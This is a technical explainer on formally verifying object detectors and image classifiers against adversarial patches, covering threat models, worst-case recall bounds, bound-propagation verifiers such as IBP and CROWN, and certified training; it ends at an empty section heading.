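# Formal verification of object detectors against adversarial patches

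## Object detectors, adversarial patches and worst-case bounds

An object detector is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list of rectangles, each with a label such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign". Driverless cars, robots and surveillance systems use detectors to find things in a camera's view. An adversarial patch is a small region of the image, such as a printed sticker, whose content an attacker chooses freely to make the detector miss an object, misplace it, mislabel it or report one that does not exist. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a specification. Here, the aim is to prove that no patch in a stated set can cause a failure on a given image.

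Early patches fooled image classifiers, networks that give one label to a whole picture. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) recounts how an attack named DPatch then extended the idea to detectors, where it degraded both the labels and the box positions of two widely used models, Faster R-CNN and YOLO. Later attackers printed patches that a person could wear or hold to lower a surveillance system's confidence that anyone was there. These results show that some patches work, but even many failed attacks would not prove that a detector resists every patch, since the attacker may have searched badly.

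### From an image to a list of boxes

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) sorts detectors into two designs. A two-stage detector, such as Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions that might hold an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its outline. A one-stage detector, such as SSD or a member of the YOLO family, predicts boxes directly from the image. Most verification work on detectors concerns the one-stage design, and *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) divides its pipeline into three steps.

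The network starts with a fixed set of reference boxes, called anchors, spread over the image on a grid. For each anchor, it outputs four offsets that determine how far to shift and stretch it, a confidence score, and a score for each class.

A formula then turns the offsets into a candidate box. In YOLOv2 the horizontal centre of the box is (σ(o₀) + p₀) · s and its width is p₂ · exp(o₂) · s, where o₀ and o₂ are offsets, p₀ and p₂ come from the anchor, s is the width of a grid cell in pixels, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Because the width depends exponentially on o₂, a modest change in the network's output can move the edge of a box a long way. Raising o₂ from 0 to 0.69, for example, takes the box from the anchor's width to about twice that.

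In the last step, post-processing, the detector drops every candidate whose score falls below a threshold and then applies non-maximum suppression (NMS) to remove duplicates. NMS keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the lower-scoring boxes whose overlap with it exceeds a limit, and repeats this with the next-highest-scoring box that remains. The SSD model that Brückner and colleagues trained to find runways used a score threshold of 0.15 and an overlap limit of 0.5.

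Even a small detector produces many candidates. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a cut-down YOLOv2 among the competition's test problems. It divides a 52 × 52 pixel image into a 13 × 13 grid and predicts five boxes per cell. This gives 845 candidates with 25 numbers each, for an image that usually holds a handful of objects. To hide an object, an attacker therefore has to deal with every candidate that would have covered it. The attacker can push all their scores below the threshold, or raise the score of a badly placed neighbouring box so that NMS keeps it and deletes the good one.

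To measure overlap, both NMS and the people who evaluate detectors use intersection over union (IoU). For two boxes A and B,

IoU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B| − |A ∩ B|),

where |·| means area. Identical boxes score 1 and disjoint boxes score 0. The measure is stricter than it looks. Suppose the true box is 100 × 100 pixels and the predicted box has the same size but sits 20 pixels too far to the right. The intersection is 8,000 square pixels, the union is 12,000, and the IoU is 0.67. If the predicted box also sits 20 pixels too low, the intersection shrinks to 6,400, the union grows to 13,600, and the IoU drops to 0.47. Under the common threshold of 0.5 that prediction is a miss, although it covers almost two thirds of the object.

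A predicted box is a true positive if it has the right label and overlaps a real object enough, and a false positive otherwise. A real object without a true positive is a false negative. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are true positives, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds.

Not every detector has all of these parts. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how FCOS and YOLOv8 dropped anchors and how DETR, YOLOv10 and YOLO26 dropped NMS. Most convolutional detectors still use NMS. Verification lags behind these changes. Brückner and colleagues handle SSD, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, and they describe anchor-free prediction heads and attention layers as highly challenging for current verifiers.

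### The patch set and the norm ball

Any proof of robustness needs an exact list of the images it covers, the perturbation set. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, give the standard definition for patches. Let x be the original image, with every colour value between 0 and 1. A mask r has the same width and height as the image, with 0 inside the patch and 1 everywhere else, and R is the collection of masks the attacker may use. In slightly tidied notation, the patch set is

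A(x) = { r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ z : r ∈ R, z any image with values in [0, 1] },

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. In words, the attacker picks a position, fills it with anything at all, and leaves the rest of the picture alone.

The set of possible patch attacks is too large to test one by one. A square patch that covers 1% of a 400 × 400 image measures 40 × 40 pixels and fits in 361 × 361 = 130,321 positions. In each position, the attacker controls 4,800 colour values. With the usual 256 levels per value, the number of possible fillings for a single position has more than 11,000 digits.

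Most verification research has studied a different set, the norm ball, which contains all images x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε. The norm ‖·‖ₚ measures the size of the change, and ε caps it. In the most common version, p = ∞, every pixel may change, but none by more than ε. A typical cap is 8/255, or eight brightness steps out of 255, which a person would barely notice. Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, point out that this is a poor fit for a physical attacker, who would have to alter everything in the camera's field of view by a tiny controlled amount. In practice that requires breaking into the system itself, while sticking something on a sign does not.

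At realistic sizes, neither the norm ball nor the patch set contains the other. A patch that turns a black pixel white changes it by 1, about 32 times the 8/255 limit, so a proof for the norm ball does not cover the patch. Faint noise spread across the frame falls outside the patch set, so a proof for patches does not cover it. Raising ε to 1 would bring every patch inside the ball, but the ball would then contain every possible image, including a blank one, so no detector could pass verification.

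The label "patch attack" also covers weaker sets than the one above. Nakagawa and colleagues cut the image into fixed, non-overlapping groups of pixels, let the attacker alter k of them, and limit the total change within each group. A patch that straddles several groups or replaces their content outright can fall outside that set. Anyone comparing two guarantees therefore has to check R and the limits on z before comparing the percentages.

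### Where the patch sits and what it does

Xiang and Mittal divide patch positions into three classes: over the object, close to it, and far from it. A patch over the object hides part of it as well as adding misleading pixels, so they, like Xiang and colleagues, exclude patches so large that a human could no longer recognise the object underneath. A distant patch can succeed without hiding any of the object. Xiang and Mittal cite a physical patch, placed well away from the objects in the scene, that made a detector miss them. Such attacks work because modern detectors have large receptive fields, the areas of the image that feed into each of the network's internal values. A patch in one corner can therefore alter the values that the network uses to detect objects in the middle.

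The position classes also correspond to different attackers. An attacker who wants to avoid detection can wear the patch, but one who wants a car's detector to miss a stranger probably has to put it on a wall or at the roadside.

Attacks also differ in the error they cause. A hiding attack removes a true detection, which adds a false negative and lowers recall. A creation attack produces a box where there is no object, which adds a false positive and lowers precision. A relabelling attack keeps the box but changes its class, which under the usual scoring adds both a false negative and a false positive. *Adversarial Sticker* (2021) shows examples on Chinese traffic signs in which a sticker made a YOLO detector classify a 100 speed limit as 40 or 30 and a "motor vehicles only" sign as a pedestrian crossing. In other images, the detector missed the sign.

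Provable defences have concentrated on hiding attacks. Xiang and Mittal argue that later processing cannot recover an object the detector misses, whereas a car that mistakes another car for a pedestrian will still stop. Where the label does matter, they suggest passing the detected region to a separate, robust classifier. The argument is reasonable for collision avoidance but weaker for traffic signs, where misreading a speed limit is itself the failure and the extra classifier needs its own guarantee. It also leaves aside creation attacks, which make the detector report phantom obstacles, so a high certified figure for hiding attacks provides no assurance against them.

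### Upper and lower limits on worst-case recall

Worst-case recall is defined for a test set of N labelled objects, a detector, a patch set, and a rule for what counts as finding an object. An object survives if the detector finds it in every image of the patch set, and the worst-case recall is the share of the N objects that survive. Because the attacker can choose a different patch for each object, this figure is no higher than the recall under any single patch used for all objects. It also cannot exceed the detector's ordinary recall, because the patch set includes the unaltered image, which the attacker can produce by filling the patch with the original pixels.

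Attacks and proofs approach this number from opposite sides. One successful patch settles the matter for an object, which does not survive, and no later proof can overturn that. A failed attack settles nothing. With a sound proof the situation is reversed: if it succeeds, the object survives every patch in the set, including patches nobody has thought of, and if it fails the question stays open. Hence

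(objects proved safe) / N ≤ worst-case recall ≤ 1 − (objects hidden by an attack) / N.

Suppose a test set has 100 objects, attacks hide 40 of them, and a verifier proves that 25 others cannot be hidden. The worst-case recall then lies between 25% and 60%, with 35 objects undecided. A stronger attack may hide some of the 35 and lower the upper bound, and a more precise verifier may prove others safe and raise the lower bound. The gap between the bounds reflects what is still unknown about these objects, so reporting the midpoint, 42.5%, would be a mistake.

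Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, describe attacks as over-estimating robustness and verification as under-estimating it. They also show how these two estimates bound robustness on a single input. For a classifier, define the margin as the score of the correct class minus the score of its strongest rival. The prediction holds across the whole perturbation set if the smallest margin over that set is positive. The margin on any image an attacker tries is an upper bound on that minimum. A verifier supplies a lower bound, usually through bound propagation, which computes a guaranteed range for each layer's values from the range of the layer before. If the best attack reaches a margin of 0.3 and the verifier guarantees only that the margin stays above −1.2, the true minimum could have either sign and the input is undecided. Applying this method to a detector first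 requires defining a number that is positive exactly when the detector finds the object.

The two limits bracket the same quantity only if they refer to the same model, patch set and success criterion. Published studies seldom match on all three, and they differ most in their success criteria.

| Work | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| Brückner and colleagues | The detector outputs exactly one box, with the right class, a high enough class score and an IoU above a threshold |
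| YOLO problem in Ladner and colleagues | At least one raw candidate box predicts the object with enough confidence, before NMS |
| Xiang and colleagues | A box of the right class covers more than a share T of the object |
| Xiang and Mittal | The detector finds part of the object, or the system raises an alert |

Xiang and colleagues measure coverage by intersection over area (IoA), the overlap divided by the area of the true box alone. A box around an entire 400 × 400 image has an IoA of 1 with any object inside it, but its intersection over union (IoU) with a 100 × 100 object is 0.06. They chose the looser rule because they want to prevent an object from vanishing, and a patch may leave only part of it recognisable. Their certified recall, the share of true objects with a proof, still differs from recall at an IoU of 0.5.

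Evidence about one patch set can sometimes bound a detector's worst-case performance on another. A proof for a large patch set covers every smaller set inside it, and an attack from a small set counts against every larger set that contains it. An attack with a single sticker in a single position therefore gives a valid upper limit on performance for "any position", but a proof for that one position gives no lower limit. The same reasoning applies to detection criteria. The union of the predicted and true boxes is never smaller than the true box, so IoU never exceeds IoA. A proof that IoU stays above T therefore also proves that IoA does, but a proof about IoA does not establish the same for IoU. A proof about small patches far from the object cannot be combined with an attack that uses a printed T-shirt, because neither patch set contains the other.

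### Verifying a fixed network and building a certified defence

Formal verification and certified defences both produce lower bounds on worst-case performance. Verification is used to establish what holds for an existing network without changing its weights, whereas a certified defence is a new system designed to make the proof easy.

ObjectSeeker is a certified defence that runs an ordinary detector on many copies of the image, each with one side of a dividing line blacked out, and merges the results. If the patch lies wholly on the blacked-out side of some line, the detector receives no adversarial pixels in that copy, whatever the patch looks like. The proof can therefore use the detector's output on patch-free images, without bounding the network's internal values. The guarantee applies only to the detector combined with masking and merging, so attacks on the detector alone cannot provide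 the upper bound on worst-case recall to pair with ObjectSeeker's certified lower bound.

Li and colleagues describe robust training, which adjusts a network's weights so that a verifier can prove more about it. Brückner and colleagues verify fixed networks, but their results hold for modified models. They first replaced the max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small window, with average-pooling layers that a verifier can represent exactly.

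Both programmes' guarantees cover only the images tested, a limit that the word "certified" tends to obscure. Xiang and colleagues separate the defence used in the field, which needs no knowledge of the patch, from the certification procedure, which needs a specified set of patches and the true bounding boxes. The certification procedure therefore runs on a labelled test set, and extending its lower bound to new images requires the same statistical inference as extending any other test score.

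### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample, which here means an actual patch that defeats the detector. The lower limit on worst-case recall is valid only if the verifier is sound. With unlimited time, a complete verifier would also close the gap, because no object would remain undecided.

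A verifier can be sound but useless, for example if it answers "unknown" to every question. A program that runs an attack and reports a proof whenever the attack fails will find many real counterexamples, but it is unsound, because its "proofs" show only that the attack failed.

Most practical verifiers are incomplete. They replace the perturbation set, or the network's behaviour on it, with a larger and simpler approximation called a relaxation. Nakagawa and colleagues explain that if the relaxed set contains every image in the original set, a proof for the relaxed set also holds for the original. A failure on the relaxed set does not necessarily carry over, because the image that causes it may be one that no patch could produce. The method of Brückner and colleagues therefore returns robust, non-robust or unknown. They make it complete by adding branch and bound, which splits an unknown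 case into smaller ones and tries again.

Papers differ in what they mean by "false positive". Li and colleagues count a certified input as the positive, so in their terms a sound verifier has no false positives. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) counts an alarm as the positive, so under its definition completeness prevents false positives.

Complete verification can take very long because, as Li and colleagues note, the exact problem is NP-complete, and the worst-case running time of every known algorithm explodes as the network grows. Among the competition's other test problems, Ladner and colleagues report on six image classifiers that researchers had trained specifically to be easy to certify. A leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, still ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. The questions concerned small norm balls and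 low-resolution pictures.

Claiming soundness is easier than achieving it, because verifiers are software and contain bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. One of its problem sets, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers hid from standard attacks to catch tools that claim a proof after failing to find a counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, estimates a network's output range from sampled inputs, and its developer calls the resulting "proofs" high-confidence but unsound.

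Rounding is harder to deal with because many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, while the deployed network computes with finite precision, and two machines can disagree about an input on the boundary. For 2026 the organisers fixed one software version as the reference and stopped counting a counterexample as a refutation if it met the output condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001. They concede that no such rule can settle borderline cases independently of the implementation.

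## How a verifier bounds a network's output

To prove that a prediction survives every patch, a verifier has to find a lower limit on the margin over the whole patch set without running the network on each image. A network with one free pixel is enough to show how this works. Let p be the brightness of that pixel, which the attacker can set anywhere from 0 to 1, and let the margin be

m(p) = 0.7 + ReLU(2p − 1) − p.

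A ReLU (rectified linear unit), a common nonlinear step in image networks, computes max(0, z), so it outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged. When the pixel's brightness p is below 0.5, the ReLU outputs zero and the margin is 0.7 − p, which falls as p increases. Above 0.5, the margin is p − 0.3, which rises with p. The margin therefore has a minimum of 0.2, at p = 0.5, and because it is always positive, the prediction holds for every value of the pixel.

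Testing a few values cannot establish this. If 0.4 replaces 0.7, the margin is 0.4 at both p = 0 and p = 1, so a test of the two extremes finds no problem, but at p = 0.5 the margin is −0.1 and the prediction fails. A gradient attack, which repeatedly nudges the pixel in whichever direction lowers the margin, would reach 0.5. On networks larger than this example, such attacks can get stuck and miss a failure. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten "eight" that a small network still classifies correctly after a gradient attack with 200 steps and 10 random restarts. An exhaustive search under the same limit on pixel changes finds a version that the network labels "two".

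### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest way to cover every value at once is interval bound propagation (IBP), the form of bound propagation that keeps a single interval for each number in the network. In the example, p lies in [0, 1], so 2p − 1 lies in [−1, 1] and the ReLU's output lies in [0, 1]. The margin then lies in

0.7 + [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−0.3, 1.7].

The lower limit of −0.3 is valid, since the true minimum is higher, but it is too low to prove that the margin stays positive. The margin could reach −0.3 only if the ReLU returned 0, which requires p ≤ 0.5, and the last term subtracted 1, which requires p = 1. Interval arithmetic misses this conflict because it treats the two terms as if they could vary independently. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) gives the simplest case of this defect. If x lies in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic puts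 x − x in [−2, 2], although the answer is always 0.

For a whole layer, Gowal and colleagues describe each interval by its centre μ and its radius r. A linear layer with weight matrix W and bias b turns them into

μₖ = W μₖ₋₁ + b and rₖ = |W| rₖ₋₁,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The new limits are μₖ − rₖ and μₖ + rₖ. For a ReLU, or any other increasing function, it is enough to apply the function to both limits. In the example, the last layer has weights 1 and −1 on two values that each have centre 0.5 and radius 0.5, so the margin has centre 0.7 and radius 1. For a patch in a fixed position, the calculation starts with centre 0.5 and radius 0.5 for every colour value inside the patch. Outside the patch, the centre is the original pixel and the radius is 0.

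The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Gowal and colleagues also tighten the bound, with no extra computation, by merging the margin (the correct class's score minus a rival's) into the last linear layer. Suppose the correct class scores 1 + h and its rival scores 0.5 + 0.9h, with h between 0 and 1. Bounding the two scores separately gives a margin of at least 1 − 1.4 = −0.4. Subtracting first gives a margin of 0.5 + 0.1h, which is at least 0.5.

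### Linear bounds and adjustable slopes

CROWN, a widely used method, extends this kind of cancellation to the entire network by bounding each ReLU with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. LeCates and Wu (2026) explain the construction in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*. Let z be a ReLU's input, with limits l and u. If both limits have the same sign, the neuron is called stable, and its ReLU is linear over the range and needs no approximation. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is called unstable. Its output lies on or above the line a·z for any slope a between 0 and 1, and on or below the line u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range.

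Putting the lower line into the example gives

m ≥ 0.7 + a(2p − 1) − p = 0.7 − a + (2a − 1)p.

With a = 0, the lower bound on the margin is 0.7 − p, and with a = 1 it is p − 0.3. Both fall to −0.3, the first at p = 1 and the second at p = 0, so neither improves on IBP. With a = 0.5, p cancels and the bound is 0.2, the true minimum. The upper line gives ReLU(2p − 1) ≤ p, so the margin is at most 0.7, which is the true maximum.

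In a network with many layers, CROWN works backwards. It writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last layer's values, then rewrites that sum in terms of the layer before, and repeats this until only pixels remain. This substitution is exact for linear layers. At an unstable ReLU, CROWN uses the lower line if the neuron's current weight is positive and the upper line if it is negative, so that the result is still a lower bound on the margin. The final expression is linear in the pixels, so it is minimized by setting each free pixel to whichever end of its range lowers the sum.

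The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier must compute these limits before the backward pass begins. LeCates and Wu's program, Luna, first runs IBP to get rough limits and identify the unstable neurons. It then runs extra backward passes from intermediate layers to tighten the limits there, and a last pass bounds the margin. Skipping the intermediate passes saves time but gives looser bounds.

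Standard CROWN picks each slope by a rule of thumb. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the lower bound. In the example, a slope of a gives a lower bound equal to the smaller of 0.7 − a and a − 0.3. This bound rises from −0.3 at a = 0 to 0.2 at a = 0.5, then falls. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the optimiser can stop at any point, and a poor choice loosens the bound without making the proof unsound.

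Costlier relaxations can be tighter still, among them the semidefinite relaxation that Nakagawa and colleagues apply to patches.

### Branch and bound

Even the best slopes sometimes leave a simple property unproved. Suppose a network contains two identical neurons with opposite output weights, so that its margin is

m = 0.3 + ReLU(2p − 1) − ReLU(2p − 1).

This is always 0.3. A verifier that relaxes each neuron separately uses the lower line for one neuron and the upper line for the other, which gives 0.3 + a(2p − 1) − p. The best choice is again a = 0.5, but it yields a bound of only −0.2.

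Splitting the problem at p = 0.5 makes both neurons stable in each half, so their outputs cancel exactly and the bound becomes 0.3. Branch and bound automates this splitting. The verifier bounds the whole problem, and if the bound is negative, it splits the problem in two and bounds each part. It sets aside the parts it has proved and keeps splitting the rest until none remain, it finds an actual input with a negative margin, or it runs out of time.

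In the original example, splitting at p = 0.5 leaves 0.7 − p on the left and p − 0.3 on the right, and both are at least 0.2. The number of splits needed depends on the method that bounds each piece. With IBP alone, the right half still has a lower limit of 0.7 + 0 − 1 = −0.3, so repeated halving produces a proof only after dividing the range into four pieces, [0, 0.5], [0.5, 0.625], [0.625, 0.75] and [0.75, 1].

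These splits divide the range of an input. That works when a network has few inputs, but a 40 × 40 colour patch has 4,800 free values, and halving the range of each once would create 2⁴⁸⁰⁰ boxes. For large inputs, verifiers usually split on unstable neurons instead. In one branch the neuron's input is at most zero, and in the other it is at least zero, so the neuron is linear in each branch.

A neuron split creates a new problem, because its condition applies to a value inside the network and not to a single pixel's range. In the inactive branch of the example, the margin is 0.7 − p and the condition is 2p − 1 ≤ 0. If the verifier ignores the condition and minimises over the full range of p, it gets −0.3 again. A method called β-CROWN builds the condition into the bound. Since 2p − 1 is never positive in this branch, adding β(2p − 1) with β ≥ 0 can only lower the expression, so

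m ≥ 0.7 − p + β(2p − 1).

At β = 0.5 the pixel cancels out and the bound is 0.2. The computation that adjusts the slopes can also adjust β, and a graphics processor can work on many branches at once. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports that the top three entrants in 2022 all used branch and bound on graphics processors, whereas every team had started on ordinary processors two years earlier.

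### Exact encodings and NP-completeness

A general-purpose optimiser can also solve the problem exactly if the ReLU is written as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable neuron with input z, output y and limits l and u, add a variable d that must be 0 or 1 and require

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·d, and y ≤ z − l(1 − d).

The inequalities force y to be 0 if d = 0 and to equal z if d = 1, which are the two branches of the ReLU. The optimiser minimises the margin over all pixels and switches d. It typically starts by letting each d take fractional values, which gives an easier linear program and a lower bound, and then branches on the switches. Tight values of l and u also help, because they shrink the relaxed problem and make some unstable neurons stable, so those neurons need no switch.

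Gowal and colleagues used this encoding to check their trained networks, with a limit of 10 minutes per image. If the optimiser ran out of time, they tried the linear relaxation, and if that also failed, they counted the image as vulnerable. Their figures may therefore understate the networks' robustness but do not overstate it.

The switches also explain why exact verification is hard. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) studies whether a network has any permitted input that leads to a specified output, such as a wrong label. If the correct on-or-off state of every ReLU is given, the network becomes linear, and a linear program can find a failing input in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The list of states is therefore a short certificate that a failure exists, which puts the problem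 in the class NP. Without that list, n unstable ReLUs leave up to 2ⁿ combinations to consider.

To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, Sälzer and Lange translate 3-SAT into it. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three statements to hold. A network can check such conditions easily, but its inputs are real numbers, so the translation has to rule out values such as 0.3 that mean neither true nor false. They do this with the function

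max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. It is the same V-shaped function as ReLU(2p − 1) − p in the one-pixel example. Requiring it to be zero for every input leaves only true-or-false assignments, and a few more ReLUs check the conditions. An algorithm that always verified networks quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe to be impossible. The original proof, by Katz and colleagues in 2017, used a different function that also let in-between values through.

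Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The difficulty depends on the number of ReLUs, and with a fixed cap on that number, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. The hardness result concerns the worst case, so it does not rule out a quick proof for a particular network and image. Anyone can check a claimed failure by running the network once, but proving that no failure exists may require ruling out an enormous number of ReLU combinations.

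### The effect of depth and patch size

Interval bounds loosen with depth because the absolute values in rₖ = |W| rₖ₋₁ prevent positive and negative weights from cancelling. For example, suppose x and y each lie in [−1, 1], one layer computes u = x + y and v = x − y, and the next recovers x and y as (u + v)/2 and (u − v)/2. The true ranges are still [−1, 1], but IBP bounds u and v by [−2, 2] and therefore returns [−2, 2] for x and y. Ten such pairs of layers would widen the intervals by a factor of 1,024.

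CROWN handles this example exactly because its substitution cancels the terms. Its errors come from unstable ReLUs. If the limits on a ReLU's input z are −1 and 1, the upper line is 0.5 above the ReLU at z = 0, and if they are −2 and 2, the gap grows to 1. Loose limits in one layer therefore widen the gap in the next. They also make more neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron needs its own approximation.

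Pixels inside a patch have wide input ranges. A convolutional filter that reads a 3 × 3 area inside the patch combines 27 colour values, each with a radius of 0.5. Under the usual norm-ball limit of 8/255, each radius is about 0.03, so the filter's output interval is about 16 times as wide for the patch. The filter can produce every value in this interval, because IBP is exact for a single linear step on independent inputs. However, wide intervals leave more ReLUs unstable, which loosens the bounds in later layers. In a deep detector, the patch also affects more neurons at each successive layer.

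A larger patch makes all of this worse. Extend the example to k free values, with

m = c + Σᵢ [ReLU(2pᵢ − 1) − pᵢ].

Each of the k patch values can lower the true margin by at most 0.5, so the minimum is c − 0.5k. IBP subtracts 1 for each value and gives a bound of c − k, which is 0.5k below the true minimum. This gap grows in proportion to the patch's area. Each value also adds an unstable neuron, which doubles the number of on-or-off combinations. Adjustable slopes still solve this network exactly because no two pixels interact. In a real network, individual neurons combine many pixels, so adjustable slopes alone are rarely enough.

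### Certified training

A developer can train the network so that simple bounds work well, instead of improving the verifier. Ordinary adversarial training runs an attack on each training image and adjusts the weights to reduce the network's loss (the penalty for a wrong or uncertain answer) on the altered image. The attack may miss the worst case, so this minimises only a lower limit on the worst-case loss. Certified training uses a verifier's bound to compute an upper limit on that loss and minimises it.

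Gowal and colleagues build this upper limit from IBP. They take the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class, and calculate the usual loss ℓ on these pessimistic scores ẑ. Their full training objective is

L = κ ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) ℓ(ẑ, y),

where z holds the scores on the clean image, y is the correct label and κ sets the balance between the two parts. Training begins with κ = 1 and no perturbation. As it proceeds, κ falls, to ½ in most of their experiments, while the permitted perturbation grows to its target size. Without this gradual start, training is unstable.

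The one-pixel example suggests why training with IBP lowers accuracy. Give the pixel's contribution a weight w, so that m = 0.7 + w[ReLU(2p − 1) − p]. The true minimum is 0.7 − 0.5w, but the IBP lower bound is 0.7 − w. At w = 1 the network is already robust, yet training with IBP would push w below 0.7 to obtain a proof. This reduces the network's response to the pixel more than robustness requires, which lowers accuracy on clean images if the pixel helps identify the class.

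Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, measure this trade-off. They train a teacher network on adversarial examples, then train a student network of the same design to imitate the teacher's answers while also lowering an IBP loss. The table gives their results as percentages. "Attacked" accuracy is the share of images that the student classifies correctly under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks.

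| Images and limit per pixel | Teacher, clean | Student, clean | Student, attacked | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 0.3 | 99.43 | 98.85 | 94.64 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 2/255 | 88.67 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 8/255 | 73.55 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet photographs, 1/255 | 46.78 | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 |

The student loses little clean accuracy on digits, but almost 20 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The total drop is probably larger, since adversarial training usually lowers the teacher's clean accuracy too.

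In return, the student's robustness is far easier to determine. For perturbations of up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10, proofs show that its worst-case accuracy is at least 65.08%, and attacks show that it is at most 68.39%. The teacher resists the attacks on 72.41% of images, but when Melis and colleagues ran the verifier on a first 10 images, with 1,000 seconds for each, it proved none of them robust. From this small sample, they record the teacher's certified accuracy as approximately zero. The teacher may still be more robust than the student.

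The best training methods are based on the interval bound, even though it is the loosest. Gowal and colleagues found that networks adapt during training until this bound becomes fairly tight. Melis and colleagues cite evidence that tighter relaxations make the objective less smooth and so harder to optimise.

Recent methods also make the IBP loss less strict. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the IBP loss and an attack's loss, while SABR propagates intervals only from a small box around an adversarial example. The SABR loss is not a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss over the full perturbation set, but the final certificates still hold because a sound verifier checks the finished network separately. In CTBench, a 2025 comparison of these methods that Melis and colleagues use as their baseline, pure IBP training reached 67.49% clean and 55.99% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at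 2/255, while MTL-IBP reached 78.82% and 64.41%. The newer methods have therefore considerably reduced the drop in accuracy, but not eliminated it.

Small differences between the newest methods are less reliable. On the two photographic datasets, Melis and colleagues beat the best earlier certified accuracy for ReLU networks by an average of 0.37 points. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) criticise comparisons of this kind, which show each method at a single parameter setting, because every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy and the ranking depends on the setting chosen. They automatically tuned each method to find its best trade-offs, and many older methods did better than their published results. Recent progress therefore looked smaller, especially for larger perturbations. SABR generally did best where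 clean accuracy was high, while MTL-IBP gave stronger certified results. All these experiments used norm balls and small images, so they do not show how much clean accuracy a detector would lose through certified training against patches.

### What α,β-CROWN and PyRAT combine

Working verifiers combine several of these methods and usually start with those that need the least computation. Ladner and colleagues describe SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal competition entry that runs a gradient attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN. If none of them finds a counterexample or a proof, it returns "unknown".

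α,β-CROWN, the competition's winner in 2026, adds branch and bound to this sequence. It adjusts the slopes for the intermediate limits and the final bound together, uses β-CROWN to account for neuron splits, and runs the calculations on a graphics processor. It can also split on functions other than ReLU, such as the logistic function that many detectors use to position their boxes. For smaller networks it can pass the problem to a mixed-integer optimiser, together with tight limits from α-CROWN.

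The tool also generates cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that hold for the real network but exclude some of the impossible cases that a relaxation allows. For the two identical neurons above, the constraint that their outputs are equal would prove the margin of 0.3 without a split. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes another addition, Clip-and-Verify, which shrinks the remaining subproblems by removing regions that cannot contain a counterexample. The developers say it more than halved the problem size and running time in one control application.

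PyRAT, developed at the French research institute CEA, relies mainly on zonotopes. A zonotope represents each value as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared variables between −1 and 1. In the example, p becomes 0.5 + 0.5e, and 2p − 1 becomes e. The ReLU of e lies between e/2 and e/2 + ½, which can be written as 0.25 + 0.5e + 0.25e′ with a new variable e′ for the approximation error. The margin is then

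0.7 + (0.25 + 0.5e + 0.25e′) − (0.5 + 0.5e) = 0.45 + 0.25e′,

or [0.2, 0.7], which is exact. Like IBP, this method moves forward through the network, but the shared variable e lets the two uses of the pixel cancel.

PyRAT can also use plain intervals, zonotopes with additional constraints, and its own version of DeepPoly, which is equivalent to CROWN. It splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, where it uses a GPU for speed. Its developers describe it as complete for ReLU networks, given enough time. On a CPU, it can widen each interval to cover rounding errors, which slows the analysis.

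## Proving a classifier safe from a patch at any position

Interval bound propagation (IBP) can cover everything an attacker might print on a patch at a known position. Because the attacker also chooses the position, a verifier can either repeat the calculation for every position or treat the position as another unknown and cover all positions in a single calculation. The main experiments with both approaches tested classifiers on images of at most 32 × 32 pixels.

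### One interval proof per position

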